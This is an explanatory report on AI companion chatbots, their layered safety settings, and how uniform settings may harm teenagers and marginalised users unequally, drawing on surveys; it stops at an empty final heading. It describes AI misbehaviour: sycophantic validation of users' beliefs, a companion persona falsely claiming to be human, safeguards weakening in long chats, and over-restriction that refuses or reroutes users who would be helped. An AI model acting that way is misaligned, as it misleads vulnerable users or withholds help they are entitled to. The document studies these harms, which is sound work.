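# AI companions and unequal risk: teenagers, marginalised users and the limits of uniform safety settings

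## What AI companions are and how their safety settings work

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker built it for that. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) similarly includes any AI system that gives a person companionship, "regardless of its designer's intention". This definition covers the many people who confide in chatbots sold for homework, email and code, whom a list of companion products would miss.

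### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

A companion app is a product built for such relationships. One example is Replika, which launched in 2017. Its users name a character, design its appearance and choose whether it will be a friend or a romantic partner. Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, reports that the number of active apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025.

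General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are assistants for all sorts of tasks, but some people also use them as companions. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, and interviewed 30 people. Some Replika users got help with their writing from it, while some ChatGPT users talked to it about their troubles. The researchers recruited people who spent more than three hours a week with the chatbot, partly through online groups for its users, so the study shows that the two uses overlap but provides little evidence of how often.

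Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, report estimates between 2% and 24% for the use of general-purpose chatbots for companionship, emotional support and personal advice. This wide range probably reflects disagreement about what to count, since asking for advice about one quarrel is very different from talking to the same character every night. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month.

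### What sets a companion apart

According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), AI companions and assistants increasingly run on the same architecture, but companions are intended and configured for a relationship with the user. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining companion chatbot* that an assistant's session closes once it has answered a question, whereas a companion keeps up one character and one continuing relationship.

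Memory makes that continuity possible. The software stores facts and earlier conversations and feeds them back to the model, so that a user who mentioned an exam on Monday can get a question about it on Tuesday. The persona is the character itself, with a name, a manner and often a face. Personas can be very insistent. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, records an exchange from November 2026 in which someone asked an Oscar Wilde persona on the companion app Character.AI whether it was human, and got the reply "I am quite human, I assure you". (Character.AI was by then bankrupt, as Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, had reported in October, but its characters were still answering.)

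Personas depend on a language model's more general ability to role-play. The model adapts its style to the conversation so far, so a user can make a general-purpose chatbot play a boyfriend or a late grandmother by describing the character. The users whom Manoli and colleagues studied also valued having a listener who was always available and patient, which no human friend can be late at night, night after night.

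The last feature is sycophancy, which Dohnány and colleagues define as a tendency to agree with users' expressed views and validate them. It leads assistants to give bad feedback on essays, and it can lead companions to steadily approve of whatever users already believe about their family, their body or their own worth.

### The layers of a safety setting

A company controls how its chatbot handles sensitive conversations partly through safety tuning, which consists of training, instructions and filters. These shape what the model will say and when it refuses or refers a user to help. The company also uses crisis referral and account rules.

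The first step is **training**, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge body of writing and the company then adjusts it. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score sample replies and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Anthropic combines such scores with material that its staff produce from their own ideas about Claude's character. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language.

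The same method also helps produce the sycophancy. People like hearing that they are right, as Dohnány and colleagues point out, so their scores reward validation along with kindness and accuracy. Training a model to be less sycophantic can also make it push back too much. Anthropic gave its late-2025 models real conversations in which older versions of Claude might already have been too agreeable, and measured how often each new model corrected course. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company had trained to push back more, did so 37% of the time, against 10% for the larger Opus 4.5. But users could find Haiku's pushback excessive, and Anthropic had deliberately reduced that tendency in Opus.

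**The operator's instructions** come next. An operator is whoever builds a product on a model, and may also be the model's maker. Its instructions go in the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains the ones for Claude's website and mobile apps. The operator of a companion product can write the companion's persona in its system prompt.

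AI developers limit what operators can do with their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that even a hint from context can override. The system level exists partly so that OpenAI can vary rules with "characteristics of the user (e.g., age)". Anthropic lets operators give Claude a different name and personality but forbids them to have it claim to be human when a user directly and sincerely asks. The Oscar Wilde reply would break that rule if the question was sincere.

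**Filters** are classifiers, smaller models that work alongside the main model and scan conversations for particular kinds of content. OpenAI runs them on text, images and audio in real time to block replies that breach the model's safety training, with stricter protection for minors and people who have not logged in. OpenAI has also rerouted sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones.

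Both training and filters are weakest in long conversations, which companions encourage. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges, and that a model which correctly offers a hotline at the first mention of suicide might, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic reported a similar pattern for Opus 4.5, which responded appropriately 98.6% of the time to single messages that showed clear risk and 86% of the time in longer simulated conversations. The two tests used different scenarios, so length alone may not explain the gap. Dohnány and colleagues argue that filters catch open talk of suicide but miss slower processes, such as a suspicion that grows slightly with every reply.

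**Crisis referral** begins when the model or a classifier detects talk of suicide or self-harm. ChatGPT directs Americans to the 988 lifeline and people in Britain to Samaritans. Claude's website shows a banner with local helplines, and Anthropic may also offer a digital safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through a crisis. Under Anthropic's protocol, fiction that centres on suicide also brings up the banner.

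Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name one person for ChatGPT to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that trained staff review each case before any message is sent, and that the message contains no transcript. Most public information about this layer comes from the companies. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that rates technology for families, provides one outside check. When its testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered helplines and persisted even when they tried to change the subject.

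**Account rules** determine who can use a service. Anthropic requires users of Claude's website to be at least 18 and asks them to affirm it at sign-up. If someone later mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI admits teenagers and has separate principles for those aged 13 to 17, set out in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). App stores also set rules. Apple will require an 18+ rating by January 2027 for companion apps that offer romantic or sexual interaction, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026).

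Many of these safeguards work the same way for every adult who signs up. OpenAI wrote that it had historically "specified a single ideal model behavior for all of our users" and added protections for under-18s later. A uniform safety setting is one set of safety behaviours applied to everybody, whatever their age or circumstances.

### The same message from two people

In a hypothetical case, two people with new accounts and no stored history send the same chatbot the same message, "I don't want to talk to anyone but you tonight." Both get the reply, "That's completely okay. I'm here for as long as you like."

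One user is a 14-year-old boy who stopped answering his friends three weeks ago. The other is a 40-year-old autistic woman who has spent nine hours in meetings and wants some undemanding conversation before bed. The companion's reply is about right for her, but it gives him approval for another night of withdrawal.

The model could not tell the two users apart because it received the same words from both. Chatbots vary their wording at random, but that variation does not depend on who is typing. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation".

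Real products often have more information about the user than this one did, which may include an age on file, a stored memory or the previous hour of conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious concern arises. In the company's internal tests of suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several conversations, the update improved the rate of safe responses by 39%. The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they would not cover a boy who is quietly dropping his friends but has shown no sign of either.

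### Vulnerable users and marginalised users

The question of unequal risk concerns teenagers, disabled and neurodivergent people (those with autism or ADHD, for example), LGBTQ+ people, racial and linguistic minorities, people with mental illness, and isolated older people. Calling them all vulnerable conflates two things.

A vulnerable user is more likely than most people to be harmed by a given reply, for reasons that may have nothing to do with belonging to a group. Dohnány and colleagues suggest several reasons, though they say much of this is hypothesis: people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, socially anxious people may come to prefer a partner who cannot reject them, and lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer. Vulnerability also changes over time. A man whose wife died in the past month may be at risk from a reply that would have been harmless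 to him a year earlier.

Marginalised users belong to a group that faces discrimination or has poorer access to support. Belonging to such a group does not determine how any one of them will respond to a chatbot. A lesbian accountant with close friends, who chats to a companion about films, is marginalised but probably at no special risk from it, while a wealthy, well-connected man at the start of a manic episode is probably at special risk without being marginalised. The two categories overlap because discrimination can cut people off from family or doctors, and people with nobody else to ask depend more on the chatbot's answer. A transgender teenager whose parents are hostile may well be both marginalised and at special risk.

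Treating vulnerability and marginalisation as the same thing leads to design mistakes. A filter that looks for signs of distress can find some vulnerable users without knowing anyone's race or sexuality, but it will not show whether the chatbot gives gay users worse advice. A company that treats every disabled adult as fragile will impose restrictions on many people who don't need or want them.

### Two ways to fail

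A safety setting can fail by allowing harm, for example when the chatbot gives someone in crisis information they should not have, agrees with a delusion or, as with the boy, makes isolation comfortable.

It can also fail by over-restriction, which is harm done by refusing, rerouting or locking out a user who would have been helped. Suppose the chatbot had replied that evening by suggesting a call to a friend and giving a helpline number. That might have helped the boy. But the woman would have learned that the chatbot treats her wish for quiet as a symptom, and she might not tell it about anything more serious later.

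In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, the company says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe and that the risk of too much caution is as real as the risk of harm. Knox and colleagues, however, define harm as leaving people worse off than they would be without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one, and they exclude a mere failure to benefit. By that definition, politely refusing a stranger may not be a harm. Taking away a companion that someone has relied on for months is harder to dismiss. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, complaints from users led it to bring the model back for a time, as Manoli and colleagues note.

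Over-restriction is also harder to measure. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. But the test used single messages and counted outright refusals, so it would not necessarily detect cases where the model gave a helpline number instead of having a conversation.

When the system cannot tell users apart, reducing one failure increases the other. If a company sets its classifier to react to fainter signs of trouble, it will catch more people like the boy but also interrupt more people like the woman.

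## The argument that one safety setting cannot suit everyone

The boy and the woman who sent the same message needed different replies, but the chatbot could give only one. The theoretical case against uniform safety settings generalises from pairs like this. Some information, such as instructions for a chemical weapon, is dangerous whoever asks for it. But Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe for Whom?* that the same advice about money or health can be safe for one person and risky for another. A company that tests its model without specifying a user is in effect testing it on an average one. Replies that suit the average user may be wrong for people whose lives are very different, and Kempermann and colleagues found that safety scores for highly vulnerable users fell once the grader knew their circumstances. If such people cluster in certain groups, a setting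 that treats everyone identically will harm some groups more than others.

That last step is an empirical question. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the potential risks of AI companions as underexplored but likely to vary by user group, use case and software design. Risk can vary by group for different reasons, and not all of them count against uniform settings.

### Three routes to unequal harm

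A difference in use means one group talks to companions more than another, or about more sensitive things. A difference in treatment means the companion answers one group differently, or less well. A difference in effect means the same reply harms or helps one group more than another.

These differences multiply, so several modest ones can produce a large difference in harm. The harm a person can expect is roughly the number of sensitive conversations they have, times the share that produce a bad reply, times the chance that a bad reply does damage. A group with twice the usual figure for all three faces eight times the usual harm.

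Public health researchers have separated causes in a similar way for decades. *Who is worthy of protection?* (Gauffin, 2026) reviews a model by Finn Diderichsen and colleagues that traces unequal health to unequal exposure to a hazard and unequal vulnerability to it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, taxi drivers and supermarket clerks had more contact with the virus because they couldn't work from home, while people with chronic illnesses were more likely to become severely ill once infected. With AI companions, exposure corresponds to a person's use of them, and vulnerability to how that use affects the person.

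Treatment has no exact counterpart for a virus, which doesn't answer people. The closest is an addition by Katikireddi, Lal and colleagues (2021), who argue in *Unequal impact of the COVID-19 crisis on minority ethnic groups* that protective measures can work less well for some groups, for example when health messages ignore their culture. They also count the side effects of those measures, such as income lost in a lockdown, and the equivalent for companions would be over-restriction.

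Each route needs its own remedy. If transgender teenagers came to more harm only because they spent more hours with companions, rewriting the replies would not address the cause. Affordable counselling, a youth group or limits on late-night use might help. A difference in treatment requires fixing the model, usually by making its replies more uniform, because a gay man and a straight man who ask about insomnia should get equally good answers. Only a difference in effect means that identical replies would still leave one group worse off. The company then has to adapt its replies to the user or find a common reply that is safe even for the people it affects most.

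In practice, the routes to unequal risk overlap. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. If they are also more easily harmed by a bad reply, the two differences compound. People with psychosis or mania may also get worse replies because, as Dohnány and colleagues suggest, their writing can be unlike most of the model's training data.

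This overlap can mislead researchers. Katikireddi and colleagues warn that studies often adjust for the factors that produce an inequality and then conclude that no inequality exists. A study that compared gay and straight users with equal hours of use and equal loneliness could make the same mistake.

### How an average can hide a minority

Suppose a company allows a type of reply if it harms fewer than 1% of the people who receive it. Of 1,000 users, 900 face a 0.1% chance of harm and 100 face a 5% chance.

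| | People | Chance of harm | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| Smaller group | 100 | 5% | 5.0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.59% | 5.9 |

The reply passes, with an average risk of 0.59%. Yet people in the smaller group face a 5% risk, five times the company's limit, and bear about 85% of the expected harm. Testing more users in the same proportions would give the same average, so the company could find the problem only by looking at each group's results separately.

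Someone who cares only about the total number of cases might not object to this, since the expected total is 5.9 whoever suffers them. Knox and colleagues list the unequal distribution of well-being as a harm in itself, though not everyone accepts that. The distribution also matters for a practical reason. If the company could identify the 100 and withhold the reply only from them, it would prevent five of the 5.9 expected cases, and the other 900 people would still receive it.

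### What a blanket refusal costs

The company usually can't identify the 100 people at high risk, so it might withhold the reply from everyone. That would prevent about six cases of harm, but about 994 people, including 95 of the 100 at high risk, would lose a reply that would not have hurt them. Whether this is justified depends on how serious the harm is and how valuable the reply would have been. Most people would accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent six deaths, but probably not to spare six people a bad evening.

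The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose is best known for arguing that prevention should aim at whole populations. *Combating Disease Mongering* recounts his warning that such measures expose everyone to side effects while giving any one person only a small chance of benefit.

Those side effects are unlikely to affect all users equally. A user with a therapist and close friends loses little when a chatbot declines to talk. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 adults, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on mental health, sexual health and relationships. Several said they had turned to a chatbot because there was nobody else. One used a chatbot for mental health support because they had "no money to pay for professional help". A lesbian respondent in a rural, religious area had considered asking a chatbot about identifying as non-binary, and expected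 better information from it than from anyone nearby. Another respondent, who had been suicidal, said the chatbot had suggested many ways to seek help.

These accounts come from paid survey volunteers and can't establish that the advice was good. Some respondents would have preferred a therapist, so the chatbot was filling a gap in care, but its refusal to help would not have made them any more able to pay for one. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a middle course between refusal and no change, with chatbots that seem less human and do more to connect people with outside help.

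Even a referral helps some people more than others. A helpline number is not much use to a closeted teenager who shares a bedroom and can't talk without being overheard. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf, 2026) draws on Frohlich and Potvin's argument that a measure aimed at everyone can widen health gaps when some groups are better placed to benefit from it.

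### Why the same reply might do more harm to some people

The invented example assumed that one group was fifty times as likely as the other to come to harm. Researchers have given several reasons to expect effects to differ between groups, though not by any particular amount, and many of those reasons come from work that was not about chatbots.

The developmental argument concerns teenagers, whose emotional responses are heightened while the prefrontal networks that support self-control are still maturing, as Nagata and colleagues explain. A companion's instant approval may therefore be more rewarding to a 14-year-old than to an adult, and the companion harder to stop using. Teenagers are also still forming an identity and are very sensitive to their peers, so constant agreement could shape beliefs about themselves that most adults have already settled. Mental illness also often starts at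 this age, with onset peaking at 14.5 years.

American law reflects similar ideas. *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend* (J. B. Branch, Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) cites *Roper v. Simmons*, the 2005 Supreme Court decision that barred the execution of minors partly because they lack maturity. Branch also notes that the brain keeps developing into the mid-twenties. On that evidence, 18 is a legal convention, and a 19-year-old may have much the same weaknesses as a 17-year-old.

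Most of the developmental argument rests on research about adolescents in general, or about social media and other technology. Some evidence is more relevant to companions. Nagata and colleagues describe research in which avatars that encouraged risk-taking led adolescents to take more risks, while avatars that discouraged it had the opposite effect. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) reports that knowing a companion was artificial did not protect users from guilt, grief or distress. Such findings make it plausible that companions affect teenagers strongly, but showing that they affect teenagers more than adults would require a direct comparison.

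Minority stress theory, as *Minority stress, distress, and suicide attempts in three cohorts* describes it, rests on the premise that prejudice exposes sexual minorities to more stress than otherwise similar heterosexual people, and that this excess stress damages their health. *Criterion and Divergent Validity of the Sexual Minority Adolescent Stress Inventory* distinguishes distal stressors in the environment, such as discrimination and violence, from proximal stressors within the person, such as expecting rejection or hiding one's identity. An AI companion could plausibly make proximal stress worse. If a girl already fears that her parents will never accept her, and the companion speculates that they won't, she may take the guess as confirmation.

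However, researchers developed the theory to explain differences in health, not reactions to chatbots. It explains why a group may start out with more distress on average, but it does not show that a particular reply will hurt its members more. The difference could even go the other way. *Supporting sexual minority adolescents* describes a critique by Diamond and Alley, who consider the theory too focused on deficits and propose "insufficient social safety" as a fuller explanation. If a lack of safety is the problem, a companion that feels safe might do more good for a stigmatised teenager than for one who is already secure.

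Chatbot research offers more direct evidence about isolation. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence, with the bad outcomes concentrated among the most isolated participants. The link doesn't show whether chatbots made these people lonelier or lonely people used chatbots more.

Conditions such as psychosis can also weaken reality-testing, the ability to check a belief against the outside world, which could make a person especially susceptible to a chatbot's agreement. Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this mechanism in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia about an incident at work, and another played a chatbot whose instructions ranged from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it. Over ten turns, each side's paranoia increased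 the other's. The simulation is evidence that a chatbot can become more paranoid in response to a suspicious user, but because no people took part, it doesn't show that someone with psychosis is easier to mislead than anyone else.

### Objections to treating groups differently

A company could try to avoid the problem by setting a default strict enough for its most vulnerable user. It would not have to guess who anyone is, so it would avoid the privacy problems of tailoring, and it would single nobody out. Rose's work lends this approach support. Dockweiler and colleagues explain that Rose contrasted a high-risk strategy, which finds and protects susceptible people, with a population strategy, which tries to lower risk for everybody. The population strategy can prevent more cases because so many people are at ordinary risk. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives the example of alcohol,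 where moderate drinkers account for more of the total burden of disease than heavy drinkers do.

In the invented example, the smaller group accounted for most of the harm only because of the numbers chosen. If the 900 faced a 0.6% risk and the 100 faced 3%, the larger group would account for 5.4 of the 8.4 expected cases, and protecting only the smaller group would miss most of the harm. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* concludes that the best strategy depends partly on how risk is distributed in the population. That distribution is still largely unknown for AI companions.

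A strict default makes most sense where hardly anyone loses anything of value, as when a companion withholds self-harm instructions or admits that it is a chatbot. It is much harder to defend for conversations about sexuality, grief or loneliness, where the refused user may have no substitute. Proposals for minors raise the same disagreement. Branch favours banning certain emotionally immersive companions for under-18s, but reports that opponents of the Kids Online Safety Act, a stalled American bill, feared that restrictions would cut vulnerable young people off from communities and information they need.

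**People within a group also differ a great deal.** In the survey by Hobbs and colleagues, 33.3% of transgender respondents felt positive about chatbots, against 72.5% of other LGBTQ+ respondents and 83.3% of everyone else. The gap within the LGBTQ+ group was more than three times the gap between its non-transgender members and everyone else. Only 21 respondents were transgender, and the question measured attitudes rather than harm, but a single "LGBTQ+ setting" would have suited many of them badly. The high-risk group in the invented example also varied, since 95 of its 100 members would have come to no harm.

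This objection is weaker against settings based on circumstances, such as a recent crisis, than against settings based on identity. Age is an awkward case because it is also a crude proxy, but the law already uses it as one.

**Labelling a group as fragile can itself do harm.** *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a mild version of this in ChatGPT. The researchers took 50 real questions from an online counselling site and asked each in three forms: unchanged, with an opening statement that the writer was straight, and with one that the writer was, for instance, lesbian or transgender. ChatGPT answered every question, and its practical advice was broadly similar throughout. But it mentioned the writer's identity for 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and only two of the straight ones. The researchers judged the focus on identity unnecessary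 in nine cases and stereotyped in two. ChatGPT warned a man who asked about depression caused by chronic pain not to isolate himself, "especially as a gay man".

The researchers asked each version three times and counted a behaviour if it appeared once, so the figures may overstate how often a user would meet it. Still, ChatGPT had in effect applied minority stress, a theory about averages, to individuals who had mentioned no such stress. Dockweiler and colleagues hypothesise that tailored systems in general make a related mistake by treating social disadvantage as a personal attribute. Such a system would add a deprived neighbourhood to the user's risk profile and could adjust its message accordingly, but it could not change the neighbourhood itself.

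Ignoring groups can also do harm. Hobbs and colleagues argue that supposedly neutral advice often fits a default user who is white, straight and Western. Gauffin gives a harsher example from the pandemic, when only a minority of American states prioritised prisoners for vaccination, although prisoners were highly exposed and many more states prioritised prison staff. Callihoo and colleagues propose a sensible compromise in which a stated identity affects the reply only when it is clearly relevant to the problem. This would rule out the remark to the man with chronic pain but allow a frank answer to someone asking how to come out to hostile parents.

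Finally, **some failures harm all kinds of users**. Nagata and colleagues cite research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left participants surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict. Dohnány and colleagues think the basic mechanism by which chatbots and users reinforce each other's beliefs applies broadly, even if people with mental illness are at greater risk. Reducing sycophancy for everyone would therefore be worthwhile whether or not groups differ in risk, and it would protect vulnerable people whom no classifier had identified, though perhaps not enough. Halving every risk in the original example would prevent harm to about three people in every thousand, but the smaller group would still face a 2.5% chance of harm. The company would need to cut that group's original risk fivefold to meet the company's 1% limit.

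## Surveys of who uses AI companions and who reports harm

The example above used invented risks. Surveys provide real figures for two parts of the calculation: how much each group uses companions, and how many of its members say a chatbot did something harmful. Most of the large surveys cover teenagers and young adults. Their headline results seem to conflict because their questions differ.

### Why one survey found 72% and another 12%

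Nearly three-quarters of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 have used an AI companion, according to a survey reported in Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). The Pew Research Center later surveyed 1,458 teenagers between 25 September and 9 October 2025 and found that only 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026).

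The two surveys measured different things. Common Sense Media defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that this could include ChatGPT as well as Character.AI and Replika. A teenager who once chatted briefly with a fictional character would probably count. Pew asked about separate purposes, so the same teenager would fall under fun or entertainment (47%) or casual conversation (16%), and would be among the 12% who sought comfort or advice only if that was a reason for the chat.

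Wording can't explain the whole gap, though. Common Sense Media found a larger share of teenagers using companions than Pew found using chatbots for any purpose (64%), even though Pew asked later in the year, when use had presumably grown. The samples may have differed, and some teenagers who chat to a character in an app may not think of it as a chatbot.

The criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 60.2% had used a chatbot at least once or twice (Florida Atlantic University, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*). Of those users, 49.2%, or about 30% of all the teenagers surveyed, had turned to one for emotional or mental health support. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 through a panel run by the research institute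 RAND and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice.

| Survey | Ages | What counted | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 13–17 | Any use of a digital friend or character, possibly including ChatGPT | 72% |
| Hinduja and Patchin | 13–17 | Emotional or mental health support | about 30% |
| McBain and colleagues | 12–21 | Mental health advice | 19.2% |
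| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |

The last three questions are similar, but the answers range from 12% to 30%. McBain and colleagues included people up to age 21, and the older ones use chatbots this way more than younger teenagers do. But Hinduja and Patchin surveyed the same ages as Pew and got more than twice Pew's figure. When results differ this much, comparing one group's figure from one survey with everyone else's from another is unsafe. Comparisons within a single survey are more trustworthy because both groups answered the same question.

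### Race and household income

Pew Research Center's survey report *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* found that 21% of Black teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with about one in ten Hispanic or White teenagers. Black teenagers were also more likely than White teenagers to have had casual conversations with a chatbot (22% compared with 14%), while Hispanic teenagers did not differ clearly from either group. There was no statistically significant difference among the three groups in using chatbots for fun.

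Higher overall use of chatbots probably doesn't explain the difference in how often teenagers seek emotional support from them. About 68% of Black and Hispanic teenagers used chatbots in Pew's 2025 data, as the technology news site Dataconomy reported, but Hispanic teenagers sought support from them no more often than White teenagers did. Black teenagers were also more likely to feel extremely or very confident using chatbots (37%, compared with 26% of Hispanic and 23% of White teenagers). It's hard to say whether this confidence makes them safer, because confident users might spot bad answers sooner but might also trust them more readily.

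The margin of error in Pew's survey is 3.3 percentage points for the whole sample and wider for any one racial group. The sample had too few Asian teenagers to report results for them separately.

Teenagers in poorer households rely more on chatbots, at least for homework. In Pew's survey, one in five teenagers in households earning less than $30,000 a year did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The share was similar in households earning up to $75,000, and 7% in those earning more. Homework use gives these teenagers more time with a general-purpose chatbot that can also act as a companion, though the two uses are very different.

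The RAND survey, described in AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026), provides more detail about people who ask chatbots for help. The researchers invited 1,727 people in November 2025, and 58.4% completed the survey. They told respondents that ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI all counted as chatbots, then asked whether they had ever used one for mental health advice, how often, how helpful it was and whom they had told.

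The share who had done so, 19.2%, was higher than the 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of these users, 42.8% asked for advice at least monthly and 91.7% found it somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers warned that chatbots' tendency to affirm users may have inflated that rating. Most of them, 63.3%, had told nobody, so nobody else would be in a position to notice if a chatbot gave them a bad answer. Friends were the most common confidants (28.0%), ahead of trusted adults such as parents, teachers or doctors (16.4%).

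The odds of seeking advice at least monthly were 5.45 times as high for Black users as for White users. AJMC incorrectly reports this as Black users being more than five times as likely to do so. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, so multiplying the odds by five does not multiply the probability by five. If 40% of White users sought advice at least monthly, for example, an odds ratio of 5.45 would mean that 78% of Black users did, about twice the share.

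The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 20.66. In the same example, that interval would put the figure for Black users anywhere from 49% to 93%. Only about 190 people in the sample had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and Black respondents were a fraction of those. The survey is fairly good evidence that Black users come back more often, but it provides almost no evidence of the size of the difference.

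McBain and colleagues suggest that Black youth may have less access to professional care or may find clinicians less responsive, but the survey did not test either idea. People who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of having also asked a chatbot. This suggests that chatbots don't simply replace missing care, perhaps because people in distress look for help wherever they can find it.

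Girls and young women also had about twice the odds of boys and young men, and people aged 18 to 21 had 3.65 times the odds of those aged 12 to 14. An age limit of 18 would therefore not cover some of the heaviest users.

### Children with additional needs

Evidence on disability comes mainly from Internet Matters, a British non-profit that advises parents. Its report *Me, myself and AI* (2025) draws on a survey of 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17, carried out in April and May 2025. It compares 188 children with additional needs to the other 812. Children counted as having additional needs if they had an education, health and care plan, received support for special educational needs, or had a physical or mental health condition that required professional help. The group could therefore include children with conditions as different as dyslexia and severe depression.

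The survey asked children how familiar they were with each of several named chatbots, and one possible answer was "I've used this before". Of the children with additional needs, 71% had used at least one, compared with 62% of the rest. Given the sample sizes, the true gap could easily be anywhere from 2 to 16 percentage points. The proportional difference was much larger for companion apps: 17% against 6% for Character.AI, and 6% against 1% for Replika.

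Internet Matters then asked the children who had used chatbots why they wanted to chat with them and whether they agreed with several statements.

| | Additional needs | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| "I wanted a friend" | 16% | 4% |
| Emotional help or therapy | 7% | 2% |
| Fun or escapism | 33% | 22% |
| Have no one else to speak to | 23% | 9% |
| Would rather talk to a chatbot than a real person | 26% | 12% |

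These differences are large but rest on few children. About 21 children with additional needs said they had wanted a friend, as did about 20 of the others. The true rate among children with additional needs might be anywhere from two to seven times the rate among the others. Among users with additional needs, 84% did not give this reason, so a setting designed for lonely children would not suit most of this group.

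The comparison also does not adjust for age. Chatbot use was 53% among children aged 9 to 11 and 67% among those aged 15 to 17. If the children with additional needs were older on average, age would explain part of the gap in overall use.

A year later, Internet Matters' *Every Child Safe Online* (2026), published in June, reported a wider gap, with 82% of children with additional needs using chatbots compared with 64% of their peers. It defines additional needs slightly differently, counting a health condition only if it limits a child's daily activities, and draws mainly on a survey of children aged 9 to 16, so the apparent doubling of the gap may not be a real trend. Its figures for companionship and escapism come from the 2025 report, so they don't confirm the earlier result.

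In the 2026 report, children with additional needs spent 2 hours and 5 minutes a week on AI tools, against 1 hour and 15 minutes for their peers. They also spent longer online in general, 26 hours a week against 21. If their AI use were higher only in proportion to their time online, it would be about an hour and a half a week, so they seem particularly drawn to AI tools.

### LGBTQ+ young people

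The Trevor Project works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ young people. Its *Latest Research* summarises a brief, released on 18 November 2026, in which 76% of respondents said they had used AI tools and 40% said they had used a chatbot for mental health support.

These two figures come from different groups of people. The first is from the Trevor Project's 2025 national survey of more than 16,000 people aged 13 to 24, published in May 2026. The second is from Project SPARK, which has followed 1,689 LGBTQ+ people of the same ages since September 2023. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't show that about half of AI users use it for their mental health.

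The 40% and RAND's 19.2% are weak evidence that LGBTQ+ young people use chatbots for mental health twice as much as young people in general, though that may be true. Project SPARK includes people up to 24, and use rises with age in the RAND data. Its question was about "support", which is broader than "advice". Its participants also agreed to take part in a long study of mental health, which may have attracted people who had more reason to look for help. Neither Trevor Project sample has a straight, cisgender comparison group that answered the same question.

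Hinduja and Patchin asked everyone the same questions and found no meaningful difference by sexual orientation in whether teenagers had ever used a chatbot. They did find some differences in what teenagers used chatbots for, particularly emotional support and relationships. LGBTQ+ teenagers may therefore want different things from chatbots, and one plausible reason is unmet need for mental health care. According to the Trevor Project, 44% of LGBTQ+ young people who wanted such care in the previous year could not get it.

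### Who reports harm

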